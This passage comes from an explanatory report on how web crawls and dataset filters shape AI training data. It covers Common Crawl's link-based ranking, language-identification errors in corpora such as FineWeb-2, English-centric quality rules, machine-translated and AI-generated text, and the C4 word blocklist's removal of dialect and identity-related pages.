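| Food magazine | newspaper | 1, 2, 3, 3 | 2.17 |
| Adalu recipe site | blog | 1, and no route from three | 1 |
| Blog | none | no route from any | 0 |

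The magazine and the recipe site each have one inbound link, but the magazine scores more than twice as high because its link comes from a newspaper that the other sites can reach through links. The recipe site's link to the encyclopedia does not raise its score. A link from the magazine would raise the recipe site's score from 1 to 2.83, even if the recipes stayed the same.

An accurate, well-written site can therefore still get few visits from the crawler, because its low score puts it behind millions of others and may leave it below the minimum. In this example, the only page that mentions the site is on a blog that nobody links to, so the crawler may find neither the blog nor the site. A sitemap would not help at first because, according to the 2018 announcement, the crawler took sitemaps from hosts it had already visited. Even after the crawler has saved the recipes, it will return less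 often if they never change.

Ranking sites by their links helps Common Crawl avoid spam. Spammers can easily create huge numbers of pages, and a crawler that treated every host alike would waste much of its capacity on them. Common Crawl considers harmonic centrality harder to manipulate than PageRank, a better-known score that spammers can raise by building networks of sites that link to one another. However, a genuine site that no other site links to can look much like a spam site with no incoming links.

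### A permanent core and an outer shell

Paris and colleagues estimated how thoroughly the crawler covers the sites it draws from. Their method resembles how ecologists count fish, by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. They used published counts of how many domains from one crawl reappear in a later one, and of how many different domains accumulate over a series of crawls. If all domains behaved alike, both counts would give the same estimate of coverage. The estimates differed, so the team divided the domains into two groups.

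The core is a fraction κ of the domains, and the model assumes that the crawler fetches all of them every time and that none disappears. The other domains form the shell. In each crawl, the crawler fetches a shell domain with probability c, and between crawls some shell domains vanish and new ones replace them. The core's share of a single crawl is

κ / (κ + (1 − κ)c)

With 1,000 domains, κ = 0.2 and c = 0.3, the crawler fetches all 200 core domains and about 240 of the 800 in the shell. The core then makes up about 45% of the crawl (200 of 440 domains), although it is only 20% of all domains.

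Paris and colleagues fitted much less lopsided values to 51 crawls from 2020 to 2025, with κ at about 0.4 and c at about 0.78. With these values, the core would make up about 46% of a crawl, compared with 40% of the domains. Combining repeated crawls narrows the gap further. Even with c = 0.3, a domain that stays online has about a 99% chance of appearing at least once in twelve crawls, if each crawl is an independent draw. This matters for datasets such as FineWeb, a filtered English corpus that pools snapshots from 2013 to 2025.

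These results are less reassuring than they look, because a domain counts as fetched even if the crawler saved only one of its pages. The model also covers only domains eligible under the crawler's rules, so a site the crawler never discovers is in neither the core nor the shell. According to Common Crawl, the February 2026 snapshot had pages from 37.1 million domains, while the link graph for that crawl and the two before it listed 134.2 million. The snapshot therefore had pages from about 28% as many domains as the graph listed, far below 78%. Many of the missing domains are probably dead, parked or spam, but the count doesn't distinguish them from small working sites.

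The shell is not uniform either. The two kinds of counts still gave somewhat different values of c, which Paris and colleagues take as a sign that some shell domains recur far more than others. So there could be outlying domains that the crawler seldom reaches, even though the average is 0.78.

They also applied the model to the German Academic Web, an archive that a different crawler built twice a year from about 150 university and research homepages. They tracked single pages instead of domains, and only about 6% of these pages belonged to the core. In each round, the crawler fetched a given shell page with probability 0.51, and 62% of shell pages survived to the next round. These values imply that about 27% of new shell pages would disappear before the crawler saved them. This figure does not apply to Common Crawl, which runs more often, but the archive shows that pages can be lost much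 more easily than domains.

### From poorly linked to marginalised

The model measures the crawl's coverage without accounting for the cultural content of the pages. Its fitted values would be the same whether its shell consisted of Quechua radio stations' sites or old wedding websites. Any claim that the crawler neglects marginalised groups therefore needs separate evidence that their sites are poorly linked.

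In *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Mozilla Foundation, 2024), Baack argues that the crawler is less likely to include sites related to digitally marginalised communities because it favours domains with many inbound links. This seems likely, since people mostly link to pages in languages they can read, but it is an inference from the crawler's design. Common Crawl publishes its scores and captures, so outsiders could test the claim directly by comparing the data for community-run sites with the data for similar sites from better-connected groups.

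A broader comparison by country is difficult because most pages do not reveal where they come from. In *FineWeb-CLaR*, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) tried to assign a region to 30.9 billion documents in FineWeb and its multilingual counterpart, FineWeb-2, using only their web addresses, and succeeded for about 26%. They give the example of an Egyptian recipe in Arabic on a French server with a .com address. Among sampled pages that had the most confident labels and declared their own region, only 41% declared the region they had been assigned. Common Crawl's statistics by continent have the same limit because they rely on country endings such as .ng and cannot place .com or .net pages.

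*Infini-News* (2026) offers some indirect evidence from CC-News, a separate archive in which Common Crawl collects news articles. English, Spanish, Russian, German and Italian each contribute millions of articles a month. The small languages in the comparison have ten thousand to a million times fewer, and their articles appear in bursts. In some months the archive has a single publisher in such a language, and in others none.

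State media can supply a large share of the pages that remain in an underrepresented language. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, identified pages from outlets that a government owns, runs or heavily influences. In FineWeb-2, these outlets account for 17.8% of the pages in Uyghur, 8.3% in Turkmen and 7.0% in Hausa, but only 1.0% in Russian and 0.2% in Chinese. More than half of the Uyghur state-media pages come from outlets classified as having a government-controlled editorial line, a category that since 2025 has included US-funded broadcasters such as Radio Free Asia. A model trained on this text will therefore learn about Uyghur customs partly from state media.

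The Māori and Scottish Gaelic figures are nearly as high, at 6.8% and 6.4%, but all the pages counted in them come from editorially independent broadcasters. Public money has evidently put text online that might not otherwise exist. All these percentages also depend on who publishes in a language and what FineWeb-2's filters removed, so they do not measure the effect of link ranking alone.

### English and other languages

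English made up 42.08% of a Common Crawl snapshot from November 2025, followed by Russian at 6.48%, according to Common Crawl figures cited in *Toward human-centered AI-assisted terminology work* (San Martín, 2025). In mid-2026 Burns, who works for Common Crawl, put English at roughly 41%. Each page is counted under the first language that a program detects, and the program recognises only 160 languages. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of language models, warns that Common Crawl shares probably undercount languages in non-Latin scripts, such as Khmer and Tigrinya.

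How skewed 42% is depends on what it is compared with. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) found that half of the million sites that Google Chrome users visit most were mainly in English. W3Techs (2026), which surveys the technologies that websites use, has a similar figure. OBDILCI, an observatory of linguistic diversity on the internet, estimates a far lower share for the web as a whole.

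| What the share covers | English |
|---|---|
| Common Crawl pages, November 2025 | 42.1% |
| Million most visited sites in Chrome, 2025 | 50.5% |
| Websites in the W3Techs survey, March 2026 | 49.5% |
| All web pages, OBDILCI's estimate | 20.1% |

English makes up a smaller share of Common Crawl than of the sites people visit, but about twice its share of the whole web if OBDILCI's estimate is right. The estimates probably differ partly because of multilingual sites, which OBDILCI estimates have five languages each on average. A survey that assigns one language to each site misses the rest. OBDILCI also estimates that Chinese accounts for 19% of all pages, whereas the Chrome data contain unusually little Chinese because few people in China use that browser.

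Bouchaud and Ramaciotti sampled a billion tokens from a 2025 snapshot and found that its languages broadly matched those of the popular sites, apart from a surplus of German. But visits are a poor standard for judging cultural coverage, because someone who finds nothing about a festival in Hausa may read about it in English, and the visit then counts towards English. A close match at the top of the ranking also doesn't help the thousands of languages that barely appear. Khanna and Li note that most training data comes from fewer than 20 languages.

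### Pages and recordings outside the crawl

The crawler misses anything inside a phone app, as well as WhatsApp groups and pages behind a login. It also misses most audio. It can save the page around a radio programme, but it stores at most 5 MiB of any file (1 MiB until March 2025), because some files are huge and some, such as live radio streams, never end. An hour of ordinary MP3 audio is about ten times the current limit, and a scanned cookbook could easily exceed it too. Countries such as India, whose state outlets mainly use radio and television, are likewise underrepresented in or absent from the state-media dataset.

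Nobody can say what percentage of the web Common Crawl leaves out. In *CC as % of the web?*, Allison (2025) asked Common Crawl's mailing list what percentage it covers. Henry Thompson, who has studied how to use the archive to study change over time, answered "0%, to quite a few decimal places". Websites now generate most pages on request and adjust them to the visitor's country, cookies and search terms, so the number of possible pages is unlimited. A coverage figure makes sense only for a defined set, such as the domains in the core and shell model.

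### Sites that refuse AI crawlers

A site can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away. Crawlers can ignore the file, but Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite two studies which found that Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, obeys it. More sites made such requests after August 2023, when OpenAI announced that its crawler, GPTBot, would respect them.

*Consent in Crisis*, by Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024), found that robots.txt files restricted about 5% of C4, an older corpus made from Common Crawl, while sites' terms of service restricted 45%, as reported by Bouchaud and Ramaciotti. CCBot reads only robots.txt, so it could still collect much of that 45% against the owners' stated wishes.

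By September 2025, 9.5% of the million most visited sites blocked CCBot and 10.6% blocked GPTBot. The rates for GPTBot varied widely.

| Sites | Share that block GPTBot |
|---|---|
| Thousand most visited | 25.2% |
| Shopping | 4.0% |
| Education | 9.0% |
| News outlets | 34.2% |
| News outlets with high ratings for accuracy | 55.4% |
| News outlets with low ratings for accuracy | 3.7% |

The share of FineWeb's text from highly rated news outlets fell from 0.46% in the 2020 release to 0.26% in the 2025 release. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also found growth in text from strongly partisan sites, but they report a rise of 12% in their results and rises of 44% and 55% in their discussion, so only the direction seems reliable. They looked for a decline in educational quality too, but found that the share of FineWeb that a classifier scored as educational rose slightly.

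Li and colleagues found a sharper change among English-language state media. Outlets under editorial control supplied 39% of these pages in 2013, about 60% from late 2016 to mid-2024, and 93% by mid-2025. The share first rose because there were more pages from controlled outlets. It rose again because publishers opted out, and the number of pages from independent broadcasters fell several-fold. The researchers applied 2025 labels to every year, but the share also rises substantially with 2022 labels, from 33% to 82%. State media made up only 0.19% of all English pages by 2025, so the overall effect on a model may be slight.

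Opt-outs could either increase or reduce the representation of marginalised groups. The most popular sites opt out most often, which raises the share of everything else, including small community sites. But where one or two broadcasters supply much of the text in a language, a single opt-out can remove a large part of it. The Hausa and Māori figures come from crawls up to mid-2024, before the steep drop in English, so they would not show such a loss.

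Some websites block crawlers by accident. Burns warns that the default settings of firewalls and content delivery networks, which many websites use for protection and speed, now silently block AI crawlers. A small museum could disappear from later snapshots without anyone there having decided to block them. Other site owners refuse through legal requests, and Common Crawl has published a registry of those it receives since 2025. Later that year, it disputed an article in *The Atlantic* and denied having lied to publishers about its activities.

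### Common Crawl's aims and language projects

Common Crawl describes its mission as preserving the public web and giving everyone access to it. It says that it tries to make each monthly snapshot a representative and diverse sample. Its executive director, Skrenta (2026), says in the second-quarter update *Common Crawl Foundation* that the data should represent the open web in "Language, Community, and Culture".

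According to the Mozilla report, the archive is not a representative sample, and Common Crawl does not curate it because it believes researchers benefit from choosing for themselves. For this reason it deliberately keeps hate speech, for example. This policy is reasonable for an archive with many kinds of users, but Common Crawl already chooses what to keep when it ranks sites by their links, and users cannot choose pages that the crawler never saved.

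Common Crawl has begun to look for some of those pages through its Web Languages project, which started in October 2024. Volunteers suggest sites in languages other than English to add to the crawler's starting list. According to an update by Vaughan, an engineer there, the project has had 266 contributions from 67 people and added more than 4,700 addresses. That is very few compared with the 45.5 million hosts in the February 2026 snapshot, though one good address can lead to many others. The project gives the crawler a way to reach the adalu site without a magazine's link. The site's score would presumably still affect how often the crawler comes back.

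The organisation has also asked native speakers to check the suggestions, and worked with language communities on CommonLID, a language identification test covering 109 languages. Common Crawl presents this work as part of a long-term effort to widen its language coverage. The organisation cannot easily tell which languages need more pages while its software mistakes some languages for others.

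## Multilingual web corpora: how small languages are misread and discarded

A Common Crawl snapshot mixes pages in all languages. Software has to pick out the Hausa pages for a Hausa corpus, because nobody can read billions of pages. Languages spoken mainly in poorer countries have few pages online even when they have hundreds of millions of speakers, according to the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (2026). A small error rate does more damage when a language has fewer pages.

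### Character patterns, scores and thresholds

Most language identification programs work with short runs of characters, called n-grams. The word "adalu" contains the three-letter runs "ada", "dal" and "alu". By counting these runs in labelled texts, a program learns that "gb" is common in Yoruba and rare in English, or that "sch" suggests German. It uses all the runs on a new page to give each language a score between 0 and 1, then labels the page with the highest-scoring language. Dataset builders choose a threshold and discard pages whose top score falls below it. Larger neural networks can also identify languages, but Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025), in *FineWeb2*, considered them too slow and computationally demanding to run on a whole crawl.

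A language detector can identify only the languages it has labels for. CLD3 has 107 labels and GlotLID has about 1,880, while people speak more than 7,000 languages. If a page is in a language without a label, the detector will either give it a low confidence score or label it as another language, often a related one.

The labelled texts used to train language detectors are also a weak point. *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) reports that detectors covering more than a few hundred languages learn most of the small ones from religious texts. The only training text for a language may be a Bible translation, yet the detector has to recognise that language in recipes, football reports and comment threads.

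### The base-rate problem

Suppose a crawl has 10 million pages, of which 100 are in a particular language. A language detector labels all 100 correctly, but also gives that label to one in every 1,000 of the other pages. This adds about 10,000 mislabelled pages, so about 99% of the pages in the resulting corpus are in the wrong language.

Precision is the share of the corpus that really is in the language:

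precision = x·r / (x·r + (1 − x)·f)

Here x is the language's share of the crawl, r (recall) is the share of its pages that the detector finds, and f (the false positive rate) is the share of other pages that the detector wrongly labels as this language. If the detector finds every page in a rare language, more than half of the resulting corpus is right only if f is smaller than x. English makes up roughly 40% of the crawl, so the same false positive rate of one in 1,000 would leave an English corpus more than 99.8% right.

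The problem doesn't show up in standard tests because they contain similar amounts of text in each language. In tests by Ortiz Suarez and colleagues, GlotLID had an average false positive rate of 0.006% across 1,351 languages. That is far lower than one in 1,000, but for the language in the example it would still produce a corpus that is 86% wrong. Penedo and colleagues add that a small language with a large, closely related neighbour gets many more wrong pages than one that resembles no other language.

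A stricter threshold removes wrong pages, but it also removes real ones that scored low. If it cut the false positive rate to one in 100,000 and recall to 60%, the example corpus would have 60 real pages and about 100 wrong ones. It would be much cleaner, but it would be missing 40 of the only 100 real pages that existed. Pages with dialect spellings, borrowed English words or an informal style would probably score lowest and be lost most often, because they look least like the labelled texts.

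The same trade-off applies to the choice of language detector. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues point out that a reliable detector that covers fewer languages can be more useful than a less reliable one that covers more, because badly labelled text harms whatever people build from it. But the languages the reliable detector leaves out get no corpus.

### The 2022 audit

For years, few people checked how much these errors affected published datasets. Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2022), in *Quality at a Glance*, recruited volunteers to read samples from 205 corpora, each covering one language or language pair in one of five large public datasets. At least 15 corpora had no usable text, and in many others fewer than half the sentences were acceptable. Some corpora also had a wrong or ambiguous language code.

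Each sample had only about a hundred lines, too few for fine comparisons but enough to show that a corpus is worthless. Volunteers could often spot the problems without speaking the language well, which suggests that the datasets' makers had not inspected the text. Dataset builders have since changed their methods, partly in response to this audit, so its figures apply to an earlier generation of corpora.

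### How well detectors do on web pages

CommonLID, the test that Common Crawl helped to build, shows how well detectors perform now. It contains 373,230 lines of text from real web pages in 109 languages. More than 80 volunteers, mostly language technology researchers, labelled the language of the text. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues ran eight detectors on it and scored them by F1, which combines precision and recall and is 100 for a perfect detector. The table shows four of the eight.

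| Detector | Languages covered, of 109 | F1 on covered languages | F1 on all 109 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlotLID | 96 | 68.6 | 60.4 |
| CLD2 | 68 | 79.3 | 49.5 |
| OpenLID-v2 | 76 | 68.0 | 47.4 |
| AfroLID, for African languages | 23 | 43.5 | 9.2 |

GlotLID scored 93.0 on Bible translations across 927 languages. For most small languages it was also trained on Bible text, so its much lower score on web pages is probably the better guide to its everyday performance, although the two tests cover different languages.

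CommonLID may still be too easy, because the team used existing detectors to find pages for the volunteers to label. The dataset therefore contains little or no text that those detectors cannot recognise, and some volunteers had hardly anything to label. The averages are also noisy, because four languages have only one line each but count as much as Uzbek, which has 43,189, so small gaps between detectors in the table mean little.

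The volunteers had labelled many stray English lines as other languages, so when making the test, the team removed lines that another program identified as English. They had to exempt Nigerian Pidgin, Shona, Southern Sotho, Irish and Scottish Gaelic because the program mistook too many lines in these languages for English. Anyone who ran the same step on a corpus without checking for this error would have deleted real text in all five.

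Using large language models to identify languages would not easily solve the problem. OpenAI's GPT-5, a 2025 model, scored 66.6 on African languages in a combined set of tests, compared with 90.6 for GlotLID. Those tests include Bible text, which favours GlotLID. Newer models may do better, but running one on billions of pages would still be expensive.

### FineWeb-2 and the two terabytes of Dagbani

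FineWeb-2 is one of the most careful attempts to deal with these problems. Penedo and colleagues built it from 96 Common Crawl snapshots, using GlotLID to identify each page's language. Earlier datasets applied one confidence threshold to every language, such as 0.7 for mC4. FineWeb-2 sets a separate threshold for each language, one standard deviation below that language's median score, and keeps it between 0.3 and 0.9. The threshold is 0.88 for Arabic and 0.3 for Swahili.

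Even so, the team ended up with about two terabytes of text labelled as Dagbani, a language with around a million native speakers and little presence online. That is more than the 1.5 terabytes of German in the finished dataset. When they looked at the text labelled as Dagbani, they found that most of it was English and German.

A later filter should have caught the English pages that GlotLID had labelled as Dagbani. It keeps a page only if the page contains at least two of the language's most common words, and the team had compiled the Dagbani word list automatically from the Dagbani Wikipedia. But editors of small Wikipedias often paste in English articles to translate later, so the list included common English words and the English pages passed. Developers often train language detectors on Wikipedia too, which may be why GlotLID mistook English for Dagbani. After the team removed the English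 articles and compiled a new list, the filter rejected more than 99% of the supposed Dagbani.

They then added another filter for small languages, based on distinctive words. A word counts as distinctive of a language if more than 85% of its occurrences, across samples of all the languages, are in that language. The team applied the filter to languages in which more than 10% of the pages contained no distinctive word, about a third of some 1,900 languages. Because some word lists were too short, they also kept pages whose web address contained a clue to the language, such as "naija" or ".ng" for Nigerian Pidgin.

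Native speakers checked 2,000 pages in each of three languages. The counts below follow from the percentages that Penedo and colleagues report.

| Label | Real pages among the 2,000 | Real pages kept | Wrong pages kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gilaki (northern Iran) | 42 | 40 | 107 |
| Bavarian | 1,389 | 1,358 | 73 |
| Moroccan Arabic | 35 | 31 | 718 |

The filter worked well for Bavarian. For Gilaki, it removed most of the mislabelled pages and almost none of the real ones, but nearly three quarters of what remained was not Gilaki. It did little for Moroccan Arabic, where about 96% of the remaining pages were in the wrong language. The team attributes this to GlotLID's training data, which represents Moroccan Arabic poorly. These three languages are not a random sample, and Gilaki was among the most contaminated of all, but they show that a corpus labelled as one language may contain very little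 of it.

### What survives for the smallest languages

FineWeb-2 lists 1,868 language-script pairs. About a third of these pairs have 100 documents or fewer. In 1,320 of all the pairs, or roughly 70%, more than half of the documents come from websites related to the Bible or Wikipedia.

Penedo and colleagues offer two reasons for this, and both are probably right. Many small languages have little else online. Also, a detector trained on scripture in a language will recognise scripture best, so it may miss a blog in the same language. Nobody can tell from the dataset how much each reason contributes, because it has no record of the pages that the detector missed.

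Either way, the result is a poor record of a culture. A Bible translation can teach a model a language's grammar and much of its vocabulary, and it can reflect a community's religious life. But it describes the customs of the ancient Near East, so a model would learn nothing from it about how people in northern Ghana cook or celebrate a harvest.

### Rules written for English

Pages labelled with the correct language must still pass rules about text quality, many of which were first written for English. A limit on average word length affects each language differently, because Chinese words have few characters, German words have many, and Thai is normally written without spaces between words.

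In *Fanar An Arabic-Centric Multimodal Generative AI Platform*, Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues (2025) describe a rule that rejects any page with fewer than three paragraphs of at least 200 characters. They attribute the rule to the C4 corpus and give the example of a well-written Arabic article that fails because only one of its paragraphs is long enough.

Arabic writing is compact because it usually omits short vowels and attaches words such as "and", "with" and "their" to the noun. The English phrase "and with their book" takes 19 characters including spaces, while the Arabic equivalent is one word of eight letters. An Arabic text therefore needs more content than an English one to reach a 200-character minimum.

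One article cannot show how much good Arabic the rule removes, and Abbas and colleagues present the wider problem as a hypothesis. To set their own cut-offs, they sorted Arabic pages into ten groups by each measure of quality and read about a hundred pages from each group. They also discarded the 5% of text that was least predictable to a model of Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written variety. This could cause a different kind of loss, because text in a regional dialect would presumably be unpredictable to such a model even if it was well written.

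FineWeb-2 automatically adapts its filtering rules to each language. For several rules, the team set the limit based on how text from that language's Wikipedia scored, for example so that the rule would exclude the most extreme 10% of that text. Models trained on the resulting dataset did better than models trained on earlier multilingual datasets in 11 of 14 languages. In some cases, a dataset designed for a single language, often by native speakers, was better still. The 14 languages include Swahili and Telugu but none nearly as small as Dagbani, so whether the rules suit the smallest languages has not been tested.

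Wikipedia is also an odd standard for some cultural material, which isn't laid out like an encyclopedia article. One of the adapted rules limits the share of lines that do not end in punctuation. Lines in ingredient lists and songs often have no final punctuation, so a recipe for adalu or the lyrics of a song could fail this rule in any language.

Web data still differs between languages after the filtering rules are adapted to each one. In *propella-1*, Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) used a small language model to rate documents on 18 properties, and compared six European languages in FineWeb-2. Pages differed considerably between languages, most in how commercial and information-dense they were, and less in educational value. They conclude that a single quality threshold could be too strict for one language and too lenient for another.

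Idahl and colleagues think the differences come from what people publish in each language, not from the pipeline. That is plausible, but they examined only pages that had passed the filters, so they could not separate the two. Their ratings also come from a model that learned from other models, and no human checked them. The model may rate Finnish differently from Spanish. If quality varies this much among six languages with large amounts of text online, a threshold borrowed from English seems even less likely to suit Hausa.

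### Translated and AI-generated text

A page can be in the right language and pass every rule even though no speaker of that language wrote it. Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024), in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, found signs that machine translations make up a large fraction of all web text in lower-resource languages. Much of this text seems to come from low-quality English pages that publishers translated into many languages at once. Such pages add nothing about the culture of the people who speak the language.

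Some developers add translations on purpose. Of the 410 billion Arabic tokens used to train Fanar, a Qatari system, 49.3 billion (12%) come from English books, scientific papers and encyclopedia articles that Abbas and colleagues translated by machine. That is more than the news, books and encyclopedia text originally written in Arabic combined. They sensibly wanted to give the model technical knowledge that is scarce in Arabic. They first tested several translation systems with human readers, but for 18% of the sampled scientific texts, the readers found none of the three finalists good. Using the Arabic token count to measure Arab culture in the data would overestimate it by at least the 12% that was translated.

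Text from language models is a newer source of the same problem. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million Common Crawl pages from 2019 to 2026. After correcting for the errors of AI-text detectors, they estimate that in August 2026 about 24% of pages with enough text to test contained writing that AI had produced or edited.

| Languages on the page | Pages with AI-generated or AI-edited text |
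|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% |
| English and another language | 20.2% |
| No English | 17.0% |

So far, English pages contain more AI text than pages without English, and the gap is growing. The figure for pages without English doesn't show how much AI text there is in small languages, because it is an average dominated by languages such as Russian, German and Spanish. If a language has only a few thousand pages, most of them could be AI text without noticeably changing the average. The estimate is also less certain than the one for English because it relies on only one of the two detectors. The other missed about 85% of the AI text in a multilingual test and was not used on these pages.

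More worryingly, the AI text appears on 27.5% of pages from the least connected sites but only 11.6% of pages from the best connected. If community sites in small languages are poorly linked, as Baack's argument about the crawler implies, they are in a part of the web with a lot of AI text. Filters that try to remove this text would need to work in those small languages.

### Why a language is not a culture

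Even a correctly labelled corpus is only a rough proxy for a culture. Arabic is an official language in 25 countries, and speakers of its regional dialects cannot always understand one another. An Arabic corpus with billions of words could still contain almost nothing about Sudanese weddings.

Even native speakers find it hard to tell related varieties apart. More than half of the disagreements between CommonLID volunteers labelling the same line were over which kind of Arabic it was, such as Egyptian or Modern Standard. Moroccan Arabic pages that a detector labels as standard Arabic may still be used to train a model, but a count by label would not include them as Moroccan.

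A page can also be about something far from where people speak its language. In their rating instructions, Idahl and colleagues warn that Spanish text about Asian markets is not Latin American content. Penedo and colleagues list the web addresses of four Nigerian Pidgin pages that their filter would have lost without the clues in those addresses. Three are sports pages, including one on Manchester United's transfer plans, and the fourth is a Wikipedia article about Japan. These pages are good examples of Nigerian Pidgin and reflect what some Nigerians like to read, but none would help a model describe adalu. A recipe for adalu in English on a Lagos blog would help, but it would be classified only as English.

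### The case for strict cleaning

Even though real pages are scarce, the main argument against keeping every page that might be in a small language is that bad data can do the language more harm than having little data. For example, English text in a small Wikipedia contaminated the word list used to filter Dagbani pages, and perhaps the language detector as well. Together, the filter and detector produced two terabytes of mislabelled pages. The statistics showed Dagbani as one of the best-supplied languages in the world, but a developer who trained a "Dagbani" model on those pages could have ended up with a model of English.

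Penedo and colleagues also tested the effect of stricter filtering by training small models on Swahili and Hindi pages, removing more of the pages with low language scores each time. The table gives the models' average test results, on a scale where random guessing scores 0.

| Pages removed | Swahili model | Hindi model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8 | 9.7 |
| 10% | 8.7 | 9.8 |
| 20% | 8.8 | 9.3 |
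| 50% | 10.9 | 8.7 |
| 70% | 11.6 | not tested |

The Swahili model performed best after the team removed 70% of the text labelled as Swahili, presumably because most of that text was not Swahili. Heavy cleaning did not help the Hindi model and may have made it worse. Each result comes from a single small model, and the scores of Swahili models trained at neighbouring filtering thresholds differed by up to a point for no obvious reason. The improvement for Swahili is much larger than that variation, but the decline for Hindi is not and could be chance.

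The experiment supports strict filtering where a language detector is often wrong. It is weaker evidence about very small languages, because every model trained on the same total number of tokens, and Swahili has far more text than Gilaki. If only a few dozen real pages exist in a language, each may be the only record of some dish or ceremony, and a filter that removes 5% of them does permanent damage unless someone keeps the rejected pages. Penedo and colleagues published a version of FineWeb-2 made before the quality and word-list filters were applied, so Gilaki speakers can search it for what those filters removed. It does not include pages that fell below the language threshold, which they would have to find in Common Crawl.

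## The C4 word blocklist and its successors

Google researchers built C4, a widely used English corpus, in 2019 from a single Common Crawl snapshot to train a language model called T5. In *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues explain that most of the crawl was gibberish or boilerplate, and that much of it, including offensive language, was unlikely to help with their tasks. One of their cleaning rules deleted every page that contained any word from a public list of about 400 "dirty" words. A recipe for adalu in English on a Lagos blog would easily pass language identification, but this rule would still delete it if the page contained a listed word.

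### A list made for search suggestions

The list came from Shutterstock, a stock photography company. *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* (Shutterstock, 2012) says that the company used the list to filter its autocomplete suggestions and recommendations. Shutterstock chose words by asking whether it would want to suggest that people look at such things, and admitted that the answer was subjective and varied between cultures. The list now covers 28 languages. These include Esperanto and Klingon, as Knowing Machines' *9 Ways To See A Dataset* points out, but no languages from sub-Saharan Africa.

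A badly chosen blocklist entry does little harm in a search box, where people can still type the word themselves, but in C4 it removes every page that contains the word even once.

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, searched pages from a 2024 crawl for the list's words. The five most frequent matches were "dick", "sex", "porn", "ass" and "nude". A rule that deletes every page containing these words would remove pornographic adverts, but also pages on sexual health, a museum's notes on a nude, an old translation of a folk tale in which somebody rides an ass, and any page that names spotted dick, a British steamed pudding. Slurs are even harder to filter by word because their force depends on the speaker. The list includes one that many Black Americans use among themselves without offence, so the rule also removes some of their speech. Hateful pages that avoid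 the listed words still get through.

### Why long pages disappear

If each word on a page has a small chance p of being on the list, a page of w words survives with probability

(1 − p)^w

If p is one in 10,000, a page of 500 words has about a 95% chance of surviving and a page of 5,000 words about 61%. A page of 50,000 words, such as a whole collection of folk tales, has less than a 1% chance. Listed words cluster on certain sites, so real pages are less regular than this, but longer pages are still more likely to be removed.

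Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, rebuilt C4 without the blocklist and compared the two versions. The list had removed between 7% and 8% of the pages, or about 28.5 million by the counts that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing datasets, publishes. Those pages contained 21% of the text, so they were on average more than three times as long as the pages that stayed.

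Much of this damage comes from deleting whole pages. When Stranisci and Hardmeier applied the same list to individual sentences that mention a named person, it flagged only 1.6% to 4.2% of the mentions, depending on the group. The crawls differ, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but deleting only the flagged sentences would probably have removed far less text from C4.

### The 2021 audit

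Dodge and colleagues also examined 100,000 of the pages the list had removed, sorting them into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others covered medicine, law, religion and infant care, and some consisted of hate speech.

For identity terms, the audit gives a measure of association called pointwise mutual information, not removal rates:

PMI = log [ P(term and removal) / (P(term) × P(removal)) ]

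A score of zero means that pages with the term disappear at the average rate, and a positive score means that they disappear more often. Of the 22 sets of terms tested, words for sexual orientations such as "lesbian", "gay" and "bisexual" scored highest, above racial and ethnic terms. The scores do not measure what share of pages mentioning lesbians the list removed. In a sample of 50 deleted documents, the team judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be neither offensive nor sexual, including some that discussed laws on same-sex marriage. The remaining majority were of the kind that the list was meant to remove.

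The audit reports removal rates by dialect, using a classifier trained on 60 million tweets and census data on the places they came from.

| Most likely variety of English | Pages removed by the blocklist |
|---|---|
| African American | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

The C4 blocklist is an example of exclusion amplification. Pages in African American English were already rare, and the blocklist cut their number relative to White-aligned English pages by about 38%. In the finished corpus, a dialect classifier assigned 97.8% of pages to White-aligned English and 0.07% to African American English. Dodge and colleagues recommended against using blocklists to build a corpus from the web.

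### How good the dialect labels are

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) reanalysed C4 with the same classifier. They counted 447,032 pages of what they call African American Language without the blocklist and 280,604 with it, a fall of 37%. But they also asked three native speakers with training in linguistics to read a sample. The readers recognised features of the dialect in only 45% of the texts that the classifier had labelled with 50% to 60% confidence, and in just 23% of those it had labelled with more than 90% confidence. Many of the other texts were strings of search terms and rappers' names.

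The 42% figure therefore describes pages whose vocabulary resembles certain tweets, and many of those pages were not in the dialect. This makes the audit weaker evidence about speakers but slightly more relevant to cultural artefacts, because pages full of rappers' names are often about music.

Deas and colleagues also searched the labelled pages for eight-token runs that matched known hip hop lyrics. Nearly 15% of the pages had a match before the blocklist was applied, and 12% had one afterwards. These shares imply that the number of matching pages fell from about 67,000 to about 34,000, so the blocklist removed roughly half of them and about 35% of the other pages. An eight-token run can be a common phrase, and a page can quote a line without being about the song. Still, this is the closest figure in these audits to a removal rate for an artefact.

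The list also did some of what its users wanted. The native speakers judged fewer of the remaining texts to be stereotyping or unsuitable for a language model to produce, although they rarely agreed on individual texts. They still judged about a quarter of the remaining texts to be stereotyping. Some of the remaining texts contained listed words that the software missed because they had a changed spelling or an asterisk.

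Even without the blocklist, only 0.11% of C4's pages had the African American label. Most of the scarcity therefore arose before this step, from what people publish, what the crawler saves and what the other cleaning rules delete.

### Later lists

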